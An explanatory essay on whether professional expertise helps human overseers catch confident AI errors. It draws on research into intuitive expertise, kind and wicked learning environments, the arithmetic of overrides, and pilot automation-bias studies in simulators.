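# Which professional training produces experts who catch confident AI errors

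## When experience produces reliable judgement, and how error-catching is measured

AI now reads medical scans, drafts legal arguments, flags odd transactions and scores people for risk. A human professional usually stays in charge of the result, and part of their job is to notice when the AI is wrong. This is easier when the output comes with a sign of uncertainty, such as a low probability or a warning. It is harder with confident errors, which are wrong outputs that come with no usable sign of doubt.

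People who rely on a human checker assume, usually without saying so, that someone who is good at a job will also be good at noticing when a machine does it badly. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied when experts deserve trust. Most of their work predates modern AI, but it identifies fairly exact conditions under which people develop reliable judgement, and those conditions apply to checking work as much as to doing it.

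European law already relies on the assumption. The EU's AI Act requires "deployers", the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Under the Act's design rules, set out on the Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must let overseers understand its capacities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, override that output and stop the machine. It must also let them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically. For remote biometric identification, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police and border uses.

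None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them and entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices.

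Neither article explains what the necessary competence consists of or how to test for it, so an employer who wants to comply in good faith still has to work out who is competent. The same amendments also softened the Act's separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must still support their staff in learning about AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level (AI Campus, *EU AI Act*, 2026). Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law's focus on the companies that provide AI systems does not deal adequately with design and working context as causes of over-reliance.

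### Fire commanders and clinicians

Two research traditions start from opposite views of whether experience produces reliable judgement. The hopeful one is naturalistic decision-making, the study of how experienced people decide in real working conditions, which Gary Klein helped to found. The sceptical one is the study of heuristics and biases, which Daniel Kahneman built with Amos Tversky. Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to pin down where they differed and found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), which came out of that work, remains the best starting point for deciding whether to trust an expert's hunch.

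Klein's tradition grew from a 1986 study in which Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco examined how commanders of firefighting companies made good decisions with too little time to compare options systematically. The commanders usually considered only one course of action, although the researchers had expected them to weigh two.

Klein called the process recognition-primed decision-making. The commander recognises the fire as a familiar kind of situation, which brings a plausible action to mind, and then imagines carrying it out to see whether it would work in this fire. If it would, the commander gives the order. If the commander spots a flaw, they adjust the plan, and they consider the next most plausible action only if they can't fix the first. The method works because the commander draws on patterns learned over more than ten years from real and imagined fires.

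The tradition took its model of how such patterns work from chess. Chase and Simon estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 of them at sight. They also showed masters and novices a board for a moment and asked them to rebuild it. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, stress that masters did better when the position could have come from a real game, but lost their advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Their knowledge of how chess games go had not improved their perception or memory in general.

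People can have real skill of this sort without being able to explain it. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first, the nurses couldn't say how they knew. By taking them back through particular incidents, the researchers identified a set of cues, some of which were absent from the nursing and medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Those cues then became part of a training programme for new nurses. This suggests that if some professionals do catch AI errors, careful interviewing might reveal what they notice.

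The sceptical tradition starts with Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies comparing the forecasts of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but predicted better in almost every case. A larger review by Grove and colleagues in 2000 covered 136 studies, chiefly in psychology and medicine. Mechanical prediction did better in 63 of them, the two were level in 65, and the clinicians did better in 8.

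The clinicians did poorly partly because they were inconsistent, which is also a problem in oversight. Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a formula to each clinician that imitated how they weighed the test scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians were inconsistent, whereas a formula weighs the same evidence the same way every time. An overseer who would accept an output on Monday and reject it on Thursday, when nothing in the case has changed, will reject correct answers for no reason.

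As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. After each interview, he felt strongly that he knew how the candidate would turn out. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted. He named it the illusion of validity.

### What makes intuition trustworthy

Both authors accept Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up information from memory that supplies the answer. It follows that intuition is reliable only if the environment offers valid cues and the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn them through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

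Validity here means how reliably the cues available in an environment indicate what is true or what will happen. A burning building very probably gives early signs that it is about to collapse, and a sick infant gives early signs of infection, even if nobody can list them. Public information about a company probably contains no usable sign of where its share price is going, because the price would already reflect it, so no amount of experience can help a trader predict it. An environment can have high validity and still involve chance. In poker, for example, skilled players find better bets but still lose many hands.

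An expert may not notice that one of the two conditions is missing. Kahneman and Klein stress that people have no inner signal to tell them whether a hunch comes from skill or from a rough mental shortcut. Larrick and Feiler report that when people make predictions with 90 per cent confidence, they are typically right about 70 per cent of the time.

People often skip even a trivial check. Shane Frederick asked students how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer is five cents. Simple addition rules out the intuitive answer, ten cents, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Yet about half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard answered ten cents, as did about 90 per cent at some less selective institutions. They could have tested the answer but did not, because it did not feel as though it needed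 testing.

Kahneman and Klein also note that people's confidence in a judgement often depends on the internal consistency of the information behind it, whatever that information's quality. Flimsy but repetitive evidence therefore leads people to hold judgements too firmly, state them too assertively and persuade others to believe them more than they should. Kahneman and Klein had human advisers in mind, but a language model can also produce a long, orderly and internally consistent answer that is wrong about the case. If their account holds for readers of machine text, those readers will trust such an answer more than they should. A checker who judges an answer by its polish is then, like the trader, relying on a cue with little validity.

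Experts are, however, good at noticing when a situation does not fit the patterns they know. Some physicians recognise that a patient's symptoms belong to no familiar category and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Kahneman and Klein explain that experts can have this ability and still be poor judges of their own reliability, because a trained physician can perceive an anomaly in a patient but cannot observe where their own hunches come from. An overseer who can examine the patient, the document or the weather map can therefore use this trained perception, while one who sees only the machine's conclusion has very little to apply it to.

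### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth worked out the second condition, the opportunity to learn, in more detail. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) calls a learning environment kind when people receive timely and accurate feedback on their judgements, and wicked when the feedback is missing or misleading. Wicked environments do more harm than simple ignorance would, because people in them can learn to trust responses that are "quite inaccurate".

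*Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015) quotes Hogarth's two standard examples, a meteorologist and an emergency physician. The meteorologist knows how weather systems develop, has plenty of current data, and soon finds out whether the forecast was right, which is why forecasting serves as the model of a "kind" profession. The emergency physician also knows a great deal but works fast and sees mostly the patient's immediate response to treatment. Some patients go home and never return, and others move to different departments, so the physician rarely learns the final outcome.

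A second, more important difference is that a diagnosis, unlike a weather forecast, affects what happens next. It leads to treatment, so the physician never observes what would have happened to the patient otherwise.

The extreme case is a doctor in an early twentieth-century New York hospital, whose story Hogarth took from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. The doctor was known for spotting typhoid fever in patients before anyone else could, by feeling their tongues. The predictions kept coming true because the doctor went from bed to bed touching tongues with unwashed hands, which gave the patients typhoid. Each time a prediction was confirmed, the doctor became more convinced of having a diagnostic skill that did not exist.

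Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) later made the distinction more exact in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, by separating the setting in which a person learns from the setting in which that person applies the lesson. An environment is kind when the two match, apart from random noise, and wicked when they differ systematically. Their running example is a personnel manager who uses a test to choose job candidates and sees only how the high scorers perform, because the low scorers are not hired. If the firm gives its recruits excellent mentors, their good results will make the test seem better than it is. If the local university lowers its standards and the strongest graduates stop applying, the manager's past experience will no longer represent the current applicants.

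Applying this framework to AI oversight means comparing the setting where professionals learn with the one where they use what they learned. They learn by doing the task for years on ordinary cases, then use that experience to decide whether to accept a machine's answer. The cases a good system gets wrong may not resemble those ordinary cases, and its mistakes may not resemble the ones professionals have learned to expect from colleagues or trainees. Professionals also see only some of the outcomes. Hogarth points out that taking one action can hide what the alternative would have brought, and an overseer who overrides a recommendation faces this problem whenever the override changes what happens next.

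Hogarth and colleagues also describe a "hot stove" effect, named after the cat that burns itself once and avoids stoves for good. Managers who try a new process and get a bad early result may drop it and never collect the evidence that would correct their first impression. Similarly, an overseer who is badly misled by a machine in the first month could stop consulting it, and would then mistake the resulting distrust for experience.

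Wicked environments can be made kind, however. The same researchers did this by letting people watch the outcomes of a random process one after another, and participants then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people typically get wrong. An organisation that cannot get honest feedback from daily work can sometimes create it deliberately.

### Good and bad professions, and mixed ones

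If skill depends on these conditions, occupations should differ in how skilled their experienced members are. James Shanteau reviewed the evidence in 1992 and found that they do. Kahneman and Klein report that he found good performance among experienced livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

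Prestige and length of training do not explain the split, since a psychiatrist studies for much longer than a grain inspector. Shanteau found that predictable outcomes, ample experience and good feedback were among the features that mattered. He also found that experts do better when the thing they judge does not change, which Kahneman and Klein had not made one of their conditions. Grain and photographs stay the same, but developers update and replace AI systems, so what an overseer has learned about one version's typical errors may not apply to the next.

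Three professions appeared on both of Shanteau's lists: nurses, physicians and auditors. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, real skill at some tasks in a job and none at others, and consider it normal among professionals. Auditors may be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict routine temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may judge well whether a firm will succeed commercially but have no skill in judging whether its shares are cheap. Neither the analyst nor the client can easily tell which judgements the analyst is skilled at.

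Klein and Kahneman came to the idea with different cases in mind. Klein thought of experts who meet an unfamiliar situation during their usual task, such as firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected structural damage. Kahneman thought of professionals who use knowledge that serves one purpose for another. Checking a machine's output looks much more like Kahneman's case, because the radiologist or lawyer is using existing knowledge to answer a new question.

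Research on transfer gives little reason to assume that professionals who are good at a task will also be good at checking an AI's work on it. One of the main findings about expertise, according to Larrick and Feiler, is that superior performance in one domain carries over very little to others; a chess master, for example, has no special ability to detect fraud. But that evidence concerns distant domains, and reviewing a machine's diagnosis is closer to making one than chess is to fraud detection. The literature on expertise does not settle how much skill carries over between tasks this similar.

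Larrick and Feiler describe a more relevant experiment, in which Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman asked doctors to diagnose skin conditions from a photograph, from a written list of every feature visible in the photograph, or from the list followed by the photograph. Only some of the listed features mattered to the diagnosis. Residents, the least experienced group, diagnosed more accurately when they read the list first. Family practitioners and dermatologists did worse with the list, even when they then saw the photograph, because accurate information in the wrong form disrupted their practised way of looking. The list did not come from an AI and contained no errors, so the study cannot show how specialists handle wrong advice. It does show that experts' accuracy depends partly on their routine, which an AI system changes if it displays its findings before the expert has looked.

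### Counting what an overseer gets right and wrong

People who oversee a machine can rely on it too much or too little. Automation bias means using the machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to commission errors, in which the person follows wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes the drug that a faulty system recommends. It also leads to omission errors, in which the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. An override, the human decision to reject or change the output, can therefore correct an error or introduce one.

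Kahneman and Klein accept that algorithms that replace human judgement need continuous human supervision, partly because changing conditions can make an algorithm obsolete. They also warn that this supervision is hard to sustain, citing evidence, first from studies of simulated cockpits, that operators become more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge.

Urging people to be more suspicious of AI can lead to more wrong decisions. For example, suppose an AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases and people reverse every output they reject. Rejecting an error then produces a correct decision, while rejecting a correct answer produces an error.

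| Who checks | Errors corrected, of 10 | Correct answers rejected, of 90 | Right at the end, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| An overseer who doubts freely | 6 | 9 | 87 |
| An overseer who doubts selectively | 6 | 3 | 93 |
| Someone who rejects one output in ten at random | 1 | 9 | 82 |

The free doubter and the selective doubter catch the same six errors, so an employer who counted only catches would rate them equally. But the free doubter makes the service less accurate than the AI working alone, while the selective doubter makes it more accurate. The random rejecter shows how much accuracy falls when someone doubts the AI indiscriminately.

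The general rule is short. Let *p* be the share of cases the machine gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the overseer wrongly rejects. Final accuracy is then

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*,

and the overseer improves on the machine only if *c*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). With a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, the overseer has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The free doubter manages a ratio of 6 and the selective doubter a ratio of 18.

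If the machine improves to 99 per cent accuracy and the selective doubter stays exactly as good as before, the machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, and the overseer corrects 6 of them. The overseer also spoils 33 of the machine's 990 correct answers, so the total correct falls from 990 to 963. The required ratio has risen from 9 to 99, so an overseer who improved the weaker system's results now makes the stronger system's results worse, despite being just as skilled.

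This result doesn't count against oversight in general, for two reasons. First, some errors do more harm than others. If a missed error does ten times the harm of a needless rejection, the six errors caught outweigh the 33 correct answers spoiled, and the overseer is worth having. Second, the assumption that rejection always reverses the answer is too severe. When a doubtful overseer can order another test or look up the original document, a false alarm takes some time but the correct answer survives.

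This arithmetic means that useful evidence must include both the share of errors that professionals catch and the share of good answers they reject. A study that gives them only wrong advice can't measure the second rate, and a count of overrides alone gives neither. A test in which half the machine's outputs are wrong also differs from a job in which one in a hundred is, because participants soon learn to expect errors. Studies need to establish the right answer even when the professional and the machine agreed, since people have little reason to recheck those cases in ordinary work.

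### Why checking may be a wicked task inside a kind profession

A checker who reviews 20 outputs a day from a system that is right 99 per cent of the time will encounter, on average, one error per five-day week. That gives the checker little practice for building skill, and even less as the system improves. Kahneman and Klein make a similar point about bank loans. They call picking out the few borrowers who will default a low-validity task because defaults are rare, and they recommend leaving it to algorithms.

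Feedback also distorts what little practice checkers get. They remember the errors they catch, but they often hear nothing about the ones they miss and remember those outputs as correct. Someone who catches six errors in ten may sincerely recall having caught every one. Checkers also learn from the long run of good outputs that agreeing is safe, which is nearly always true. This can happen without laziness or poor training, even to a professional whose unaided judgement formed under excellent conditions. Checking a machine that rarely fails may therefore be a wicked task even in a kind profession.

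The argument could be wrong because it assumes that catching errors needs its own practice. If a confident error usually conflicts with something the expert can see in the case, the expert's ordinary ability to notice a mismatch may be enough, and years of doing the task would be the right training. The loan comparison is imperfect for the same reason. A loan file may contain no sign of a future default, whereas an expert can check a wrong reading against the scan or a misquoted judgment against the original text. Which account is more accurate probably depends on the work, and five questions help to find out for any given profession.

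1. Are there valid cues that the output is wrong? The cues may lie in the case or in the machine's pattern of failure, but they have to exist. If right and wrong outputs look alike in every respect open to the checker, no amount of training will separate them.

2. How fast does the truth come back? A forecaster knows by the next day. An official who predicts harm to a child may wait years, and may never hear.

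3. Does the checker get feedback on overrides in particular? A profession can have prompt feedback on its results in general and none on whether rejecting the machine was the right call.

4. Is there an independent check, meaning evidence about the case that does not come from the machine? A second instrument or an original document can settle a doubt that would otherwise stay a matter of confidence against confidence. Asking the same system whether it is sure does not qualify.

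5. What does a miss cost the checker, and what does a false alarm cost? These personal costs can differ from the costs to the patient or client. A professional who faces blame for overruling a machine that turns out to be right, and none for following one that turns out to be wrong, has good reason to agree with it whatever their training.

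## Airline pilots and false cockpit warnings

Airline pilots should be good at catching a machine's mistakes. They have supervised automation for decades, they practise for its failures, and they have several instruments to check any one reading against. If skill at a job carries over to checking a machine that does the job, pilots should show it. Researchers have tested this in simulators since the early 1990s.

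### How pilots learn to check

Pilots do much of their training in a simulator, where an instructor can simulate an engine failure or a false instrument reading and then explain to the crew what they missed. Ordinary flights rarely provide this feedback, so airlines create it in training.

Pilots also use written procedures. US rules require an airline to have an approved check procedure for every type of aircraft, covering both routine stages of flight and emergencies. The crew must not have to rely on memory for the items. Many airlines also teach a fixed order for making decisions. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger et al., 2024) describes one such model, FOR-DEC, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. The dash marks a pause for reflection before the decision.

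An airliner has two pilots, who check each other and the computers. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) gives two examples of standard procedure for checking the flight management computer, which plans and follows the route. When it calculates a new point for starting the descent, the crew checks it with a rough calculation of its own. When it turns the aircraft onto a new course, the crew consults a chart. Pilots in the United States can also report their mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and other crews can learn from the reports.

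Pilots also take a proficiency check, usually every 6 or 12 months. According to *Line pilot performance of memory items*, they typically review their memorized emergency steps only before these checks, and arrive ready for questions about them. Their results may therefore be a poor guide to how they would perform on an ordinary flight months later. Any test of whether pilots notice false warnings has the same problem, because a pilot in a simulator expects something to go wrong.

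Ordinary flights give pilots prompt, accurate feedback on how well they fly, but very little on how well they check the computers. The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) called watching such reliable computers "a classic vigilance task", meaning that a person must stay alert for a signal that hardly ever comes. A pilot may check the descent calculation a thousand times and find it right every time, in which case those flights would have been just as uneventful without the checks.

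### The wrong engine and the false fire

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared two kinds of electronic checklist with the traditional paper one in a simulated engine shutdown. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots with that checklist, 75 per cent followed the advice, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Only 25 per cent of those with a paper checklist made the same error.

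Mosier and colleagues thought that an electronic checklist could encourage crews to read the state of the aircraft from the checklist instead of from the aircraft's own instruments. They had a similar worry about crews who performed the steps from memory. In both cases, crews follow the procedure more automatically and have fewer reasons to stop and gather information, so they can make this kind of mistake even without a computer.

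In 1998, Kathleen Mosier and other colleagues published a broader experiment with pilots who flew highly automated airliners. According to the trade publication Aviation Today, the pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded them that five indicators of an engine fire were available besides the alerting system. The system then announced a fire that did not exist.

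Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine in response. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They also missed about 55 per cent of the other automation failures, which came without an alert.

The pilots can be partly defended, because an airliner can usually continue with one engine fewer, whereas an unattended engine fire can destroy it. A needless shutdown may therefore be the less dangerous mistake. This defence does not apply to the 1992 experiment, in which pilots shut down a healthy engine and left the other one burning. It also conflicts with the pilots' own questionnaire answers about which action was safer.

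When the pilots in the 1998 experiment explained their decision, 67 per cent remembered at least one supporting sign of fire that had not been there. A pilot with such a memory will think the decision was well founded and see no mistake to learn from. These false memories also limit what confidential reports can reveal, since pilots can't report an error they remember as good judgement.

False memories also make it harder to work out what went wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow the machine without consulting available evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which they know about the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. The first calls for a routine that makes pilots check their gauges, and the second for a reason to believe them. Interviews alone can't reliably separate the two if pilots misremember the gauges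 as matching the warning.

### What people miss without an automated aid

These results would mean less if people missed just as much without automation. Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested that with 80 students, half of whom had an automated aid. In the experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching gauges and a map. They had to press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events over eight simulated flights.

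The aid announced events and recommended a response. It did not announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told the students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events where the aid gave no prompt, while students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same events. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. So the aid made people less vigilant, even though nothing had changed on the gauges.

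Still, the aided group gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 compared with 83.68 for the unaided group.

| Type of event | Number | Correct responses by aided students | Correct responses from always obeying the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.03 | 88 |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.56 | 0 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.67 | 88 |

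Someone who simply obeyed the aid would have scored 88 out of 100, so human supervision added less than one correct response per hundred events. The students responded correctly to 5.64 events on which the aid failed, but failed to do so on 4.97 events on which it was right. They corrected 47 per cent of its errors and missed about 6 per cent of the events on which its instructions were correct. The first rate is about 8 times the second, and with an aid this accurate it must be more than 7.3 times the second for supervision to improve the score. Some of the misses were probably slow or mistaken button presses rather than deliberate rejections of the aid's instructions, but they lowered the score by the same amount.

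The students followed most of the aid's errors even though they knew it could be wrong. When it gave an instruction, it was right 94 per cent of the time, but they put the figure at about 82 per cent. This suggests that telling people a machine can be wrong is not enough to stop them following its errors.

The experiment is limited as evidence about professionals because the students had only a few minutes of practice, took part for course credit and had no career at stake. It isolates the effect of the aid, while the 1998 experiment shows that professional training doesn't remove the problem. The two experiments used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much training reduces the problem.

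### Where attention goes

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews this research and explains much of it by how operators divide their attention. An operator with several tasks gives less attention to one handled by a machine that seems reliable, and more to the manual tasks. That is sensible most of the time, since the manual tasks need the attention. When the machine fails, however, the operator isn't looking at the display, or is looking without taking in what it shows.

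They call this failure to monitor complacency, and it appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias also affected experts, beginners and teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. If they are right about teams, a second pilot provides less protection than one might expect, perhaps because both pilots watch the same display.

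Some of the best evidence comes from air traffic controllers. Metzger and Parasuraman recorded the eye movements of controllers using a computer aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid failed to flag a conflict, the controllers who missed it had looked at the radar display less than those who caught it. Their skill at recognising conflicts didn't help with aircraft they weren't watching.

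Pilots can also stop thinking about the flight altogether. In a 747-400 simulator, Casner and colleagues asked pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 11.7 per cent when they steered by hand with computer guidance, and to 6.9 per cent when they flew using only the basic instruments.

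Competition between tasks can't be the full explanation, though. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found automation bias among people who had only one task, such as interpreting a heart trace with computer help. They also describe an earlier finding by Skitka's group that, when all the evidence was easy to see, people who believed that computers make better decisions were more likely to follow advice that contradicted the evidence. Effort and attention mattered more when the evidence was harder to get. A cockpit routine that makes pilots look at the gauges should therefore help with lapses in effort and attention, but will do less for a pilot who sees the gauges and still believes the computer.

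### Wrong advice about ice

Icing is a good test of advice because the right response depends on where the ice forms. If ice on the wings makes an aircraft stall, the pilot generally has to lower the nose and add power. A stall caused by ice on the tail can require nearly the opposite. A decision aid that identifies the wrong kind can therefore lead the pilot to make the stall worse.

Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested such an aid in a simulator in 2001. Pilots stalled in 30 per cent of cases without the aid and in 89 per cent when it gave wrong advice. An expert's unaided accuracy is thus a poor guide to their accuracy after seeing bad advice.

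In 2006, John McGuirl and Sarter tried a remedy with 30 instructor pilots. Half knew only how reliable the icing aid was overall, while the other half also saw its confidence in each case, updated during the flight. The second group stalled less often and was more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working.

An overall accuracy figure doesn't help a pilot tell a good recommendation from a bad one. A pilot who knows only that an aid is right in, say, 80% of cases can follow it every time or reject some recommendations more or less at random. With a confidence reading for each case, the pilot can question the recommendations most likely to be wrong. The updates probably also helped because pilots felt free to abandon a course of action they had already started when confidence dropped.

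This works only when the machine usefully signals that it may be wrong. It does not help with confident errors, and could make them more persuasive by putting a high number beside them. Zhang and colleagues point out that well-calibrated confidence scores, which match how often the system is right, are often difficult to achieve, and that models can be wrong with high confidence.

A more recent experiment at Delft University of Technology also involved icing, but gave pilots no advice. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) asked 20 licensed pilots, nearly all of them airline captains or first officers, to fly a simulated light aircraft. They told the pilots they were evaluating the simulator's realism. Each pilot met a gradual engine failure and a gradual build-up of ice, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot.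 Neither problem set off a warning.

With the autopilot on, eight of the 20 pilots noticed the ice only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand. The average difference in detection time was about eight seconds, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pilots took almost the same time to notice the engine failure, 20.4 seconds on autopilot and 20.75 by hand. Most pilots on autopilot spotted it from the engine's pressure gauge, and the researchers suggest that the autopilot had freed them to scan their instruments.

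The engine failure appeared on a gauge, but no display showed the ice, and the autopilot hid its effect by pushing the control column forward to hold the aircraft level. Pilots could feel that movement if they kept their hands on the column. Two of the 13 who did so found the problem only after the stall had begun, compared with six of the seven who did not. Some newer aircraft have controls that don't move with the autopilot, so even diligent pilots don't get this cue.

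Flying by hand did not guarantee early detection either. The two pilots who noticed the ice late while flying manually seem to have corrected for it without realizing it. Some pilots also noticed a problem without identifying its cause. All the pilots diagnosed the engine failure correctly, but only six named ice as a plausible cause of the other problem.

### Experience, accountability and fading skills

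Jovchevski and colleagues report that the more experienced pilots in the 1998 experiment were more susceptible to omission errors. All the pilots were professionals, so the experiment compared more experience with less, not training with no training. Long experience may also be associated with other factors, such as age or years of trouble-free automation. The result doesn't prove that flying makes people worse at checking, but it doesn't support the assumption that more flying makes them better.

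Among student pilots, experience did seem to help. Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, gave 30 student pilots false satellite-navigation data in three simulated flights. The flights imitated GPS spoofing, a real attack in which a receiver accepts counterfeit signals as genuine. No alarm sounded, so the false readings were confident errors. The students ranged from beginners to holders of commercial licences or instructor ratings.

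The beginners took 52 seconds on average to respond, and the most advanced group took 42. The advanced students also divided their attention more evenly between instruments and more often radioed for help when unsure. Experience helped less with diagnosis. Students at every level first blamed a faulty instrument or radio and looked for evidence that confirmed their guess.

These figures call for some caution. Durieux and colleagues report a critical value of 7.71 for the difference in response times, but it should be about 3.35 for a comparison of three groups totalling 30 people. A single analyst coded the signs of bias, using unvalidated measures. The simulator could not falsify the moving map, so an attentive student could compare the false displays with a correct one.

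In the 1998 experiment, the researchers tried to make some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots in any group who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, so careful pilots may simply be the kind who also feel responsible. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later reduced errors in an experiment with students by making them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Professional pilots may already feel about as accountable as an experimenter can make them.

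An airline would probably learn little about which pilots are best at checking automation by asking how much they trust it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 US military aviators who had automation available for four tasks at once. Neither the aviators' general inclination to trust technology nor their stated trust in this system predicted how they used it. They were more likely to follow its prompts when their mental workload was higher, when they had the least capacity to check them.

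The clearest evidence on whether flying skill and checking skill go together comes from Casner and colleagues, who tested 16 working 747-400 pilots with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours. Only two at least sometimes practised with the autopilot and other flying aids all switched off. Even so, the pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft. When they flew an arrival by hand using the basic instruments, they strayed from just one of 48 assigned courses.

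They had more trouble with the mental work that computers had taken over, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. They missed five of 32 altitude assignments during conventional navigation, by an average of 4,686 feet. None of the 16 had been practising these navigation skills. In a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, hand-eye skills also lasted through four months without flying, while skills such as recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations declined significantly.

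To test how well pilots recognised failures, Casner's team secretly disabled the warnings and introduced three faults. Two affected only the pilot's own heading indicator or altimeter, so pilots could detect them by checking the other instruments. The third was a blockage that made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong in the same way, so comparing the displays could not reveal it. Pilots had to notice that the airspeed did not fit the aircraft's power and attitude.

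Recognising a failed instrument is the part of flying most like catching an AI error, and it is one of the mental skills that fade. Practice at handling the aircraft does not preserve it. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on also tended to do worse on the mental tasks, so active supervision may help preserve these skills. But this was a correlation among 16 volunteers, and pilots with weaker skills might also find it harder to stay engaged.

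### AI advice in the cockpit

Most of this research used simple aids that issued a warning or a short instruction. Newer systems can use many kinds of information to recommend a whole plan, such as diverting to a particular airport after a failure. That gives the pilot much more to check, often in very little time.

Zhang and colleagues had 32 professional pilots make a series of diversion decisions. One version of their AI system recommended up to three airports once an emergency had begun. Another gave no recommendations but continuously marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, starting during normal flight. A third version combined the two. In a fourth condition, pilots had no AI.

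The researchers expected a recommendation to make pilots reason backwards, starting from the machine's answer and looking for reasons to accept it, while continuous information would let them reason forwards from the situation. Pilots who had continuous information did think more about matters beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when it came with recommendations. Continuous information suits the way experts work because it shows them the situation before they see an answer. However, the benefit was fragile, and the researchers found that this forward reasoning could be interrupted.

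Developers are also testing language models in simulated cockpits. *LeRAAT* (2025) connects one to a flight simulator to recommend, for example, an alternate airport that suits the weather and the failed systems. Professional pilots gave it a first evaluation. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) tested a language model's guidance with eight pilots in virtual reality, comparing guidance that adapted to the pilot with random guidance and a plain checklist. These projects evaluated whether the advice was relevant and improved performance, not whether pilots would reject a fluent recommendation that was wrong. Eight pilots would also be too few to settle that question.

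Training alone is unlikely to stop pilots from trusting false cockpit warnings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among users as highly trained as pilots. Each philosophy has its own risks, and both depend on manufacturers explaining their approach clearly and applying it consistently.

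### Staged failures and real rescues

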